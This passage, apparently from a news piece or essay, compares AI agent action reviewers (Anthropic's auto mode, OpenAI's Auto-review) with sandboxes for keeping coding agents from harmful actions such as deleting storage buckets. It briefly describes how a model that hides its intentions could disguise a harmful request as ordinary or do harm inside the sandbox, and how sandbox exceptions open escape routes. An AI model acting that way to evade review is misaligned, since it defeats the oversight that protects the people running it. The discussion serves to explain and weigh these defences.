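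The companies don't claim that their reviewers guarantee safety. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and recommends using it in addition to a well-designed sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide such guarantees. They add that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look ordinary or do the harm inside the sandbox.

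The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a reviewer should be in a position to let through. Willison is right about attackers, because they can search for the cases the reviewer gets wrong. A sandbox is a better defence against them, although it can have bugs too, and every exception for a website or a package opens a possible way out. The companies have the better argument about honest mistakes. If a sandbox lets an agent remove any of the 12 buckets, it won't stop the agent from removing the one that holds the accounts, but a reviewer might.

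This also suggests how trust could widen as models improve. Better test results are a good reason to let an agent choose more of the buckets itself, within a limit that keeps every deletion recoverable, but a weaker reason to give it a login that can delete permanently. Competence is only part of why employees have their permissions. Shajari points out that supervision, separation of duties and the prospect of losing their jobs also restrain them, and that agents don't respond to such incentives as people do. Even with those restraints, a sensible company doesn't let a trusted employee acting alone erase its accounts and all the backups.
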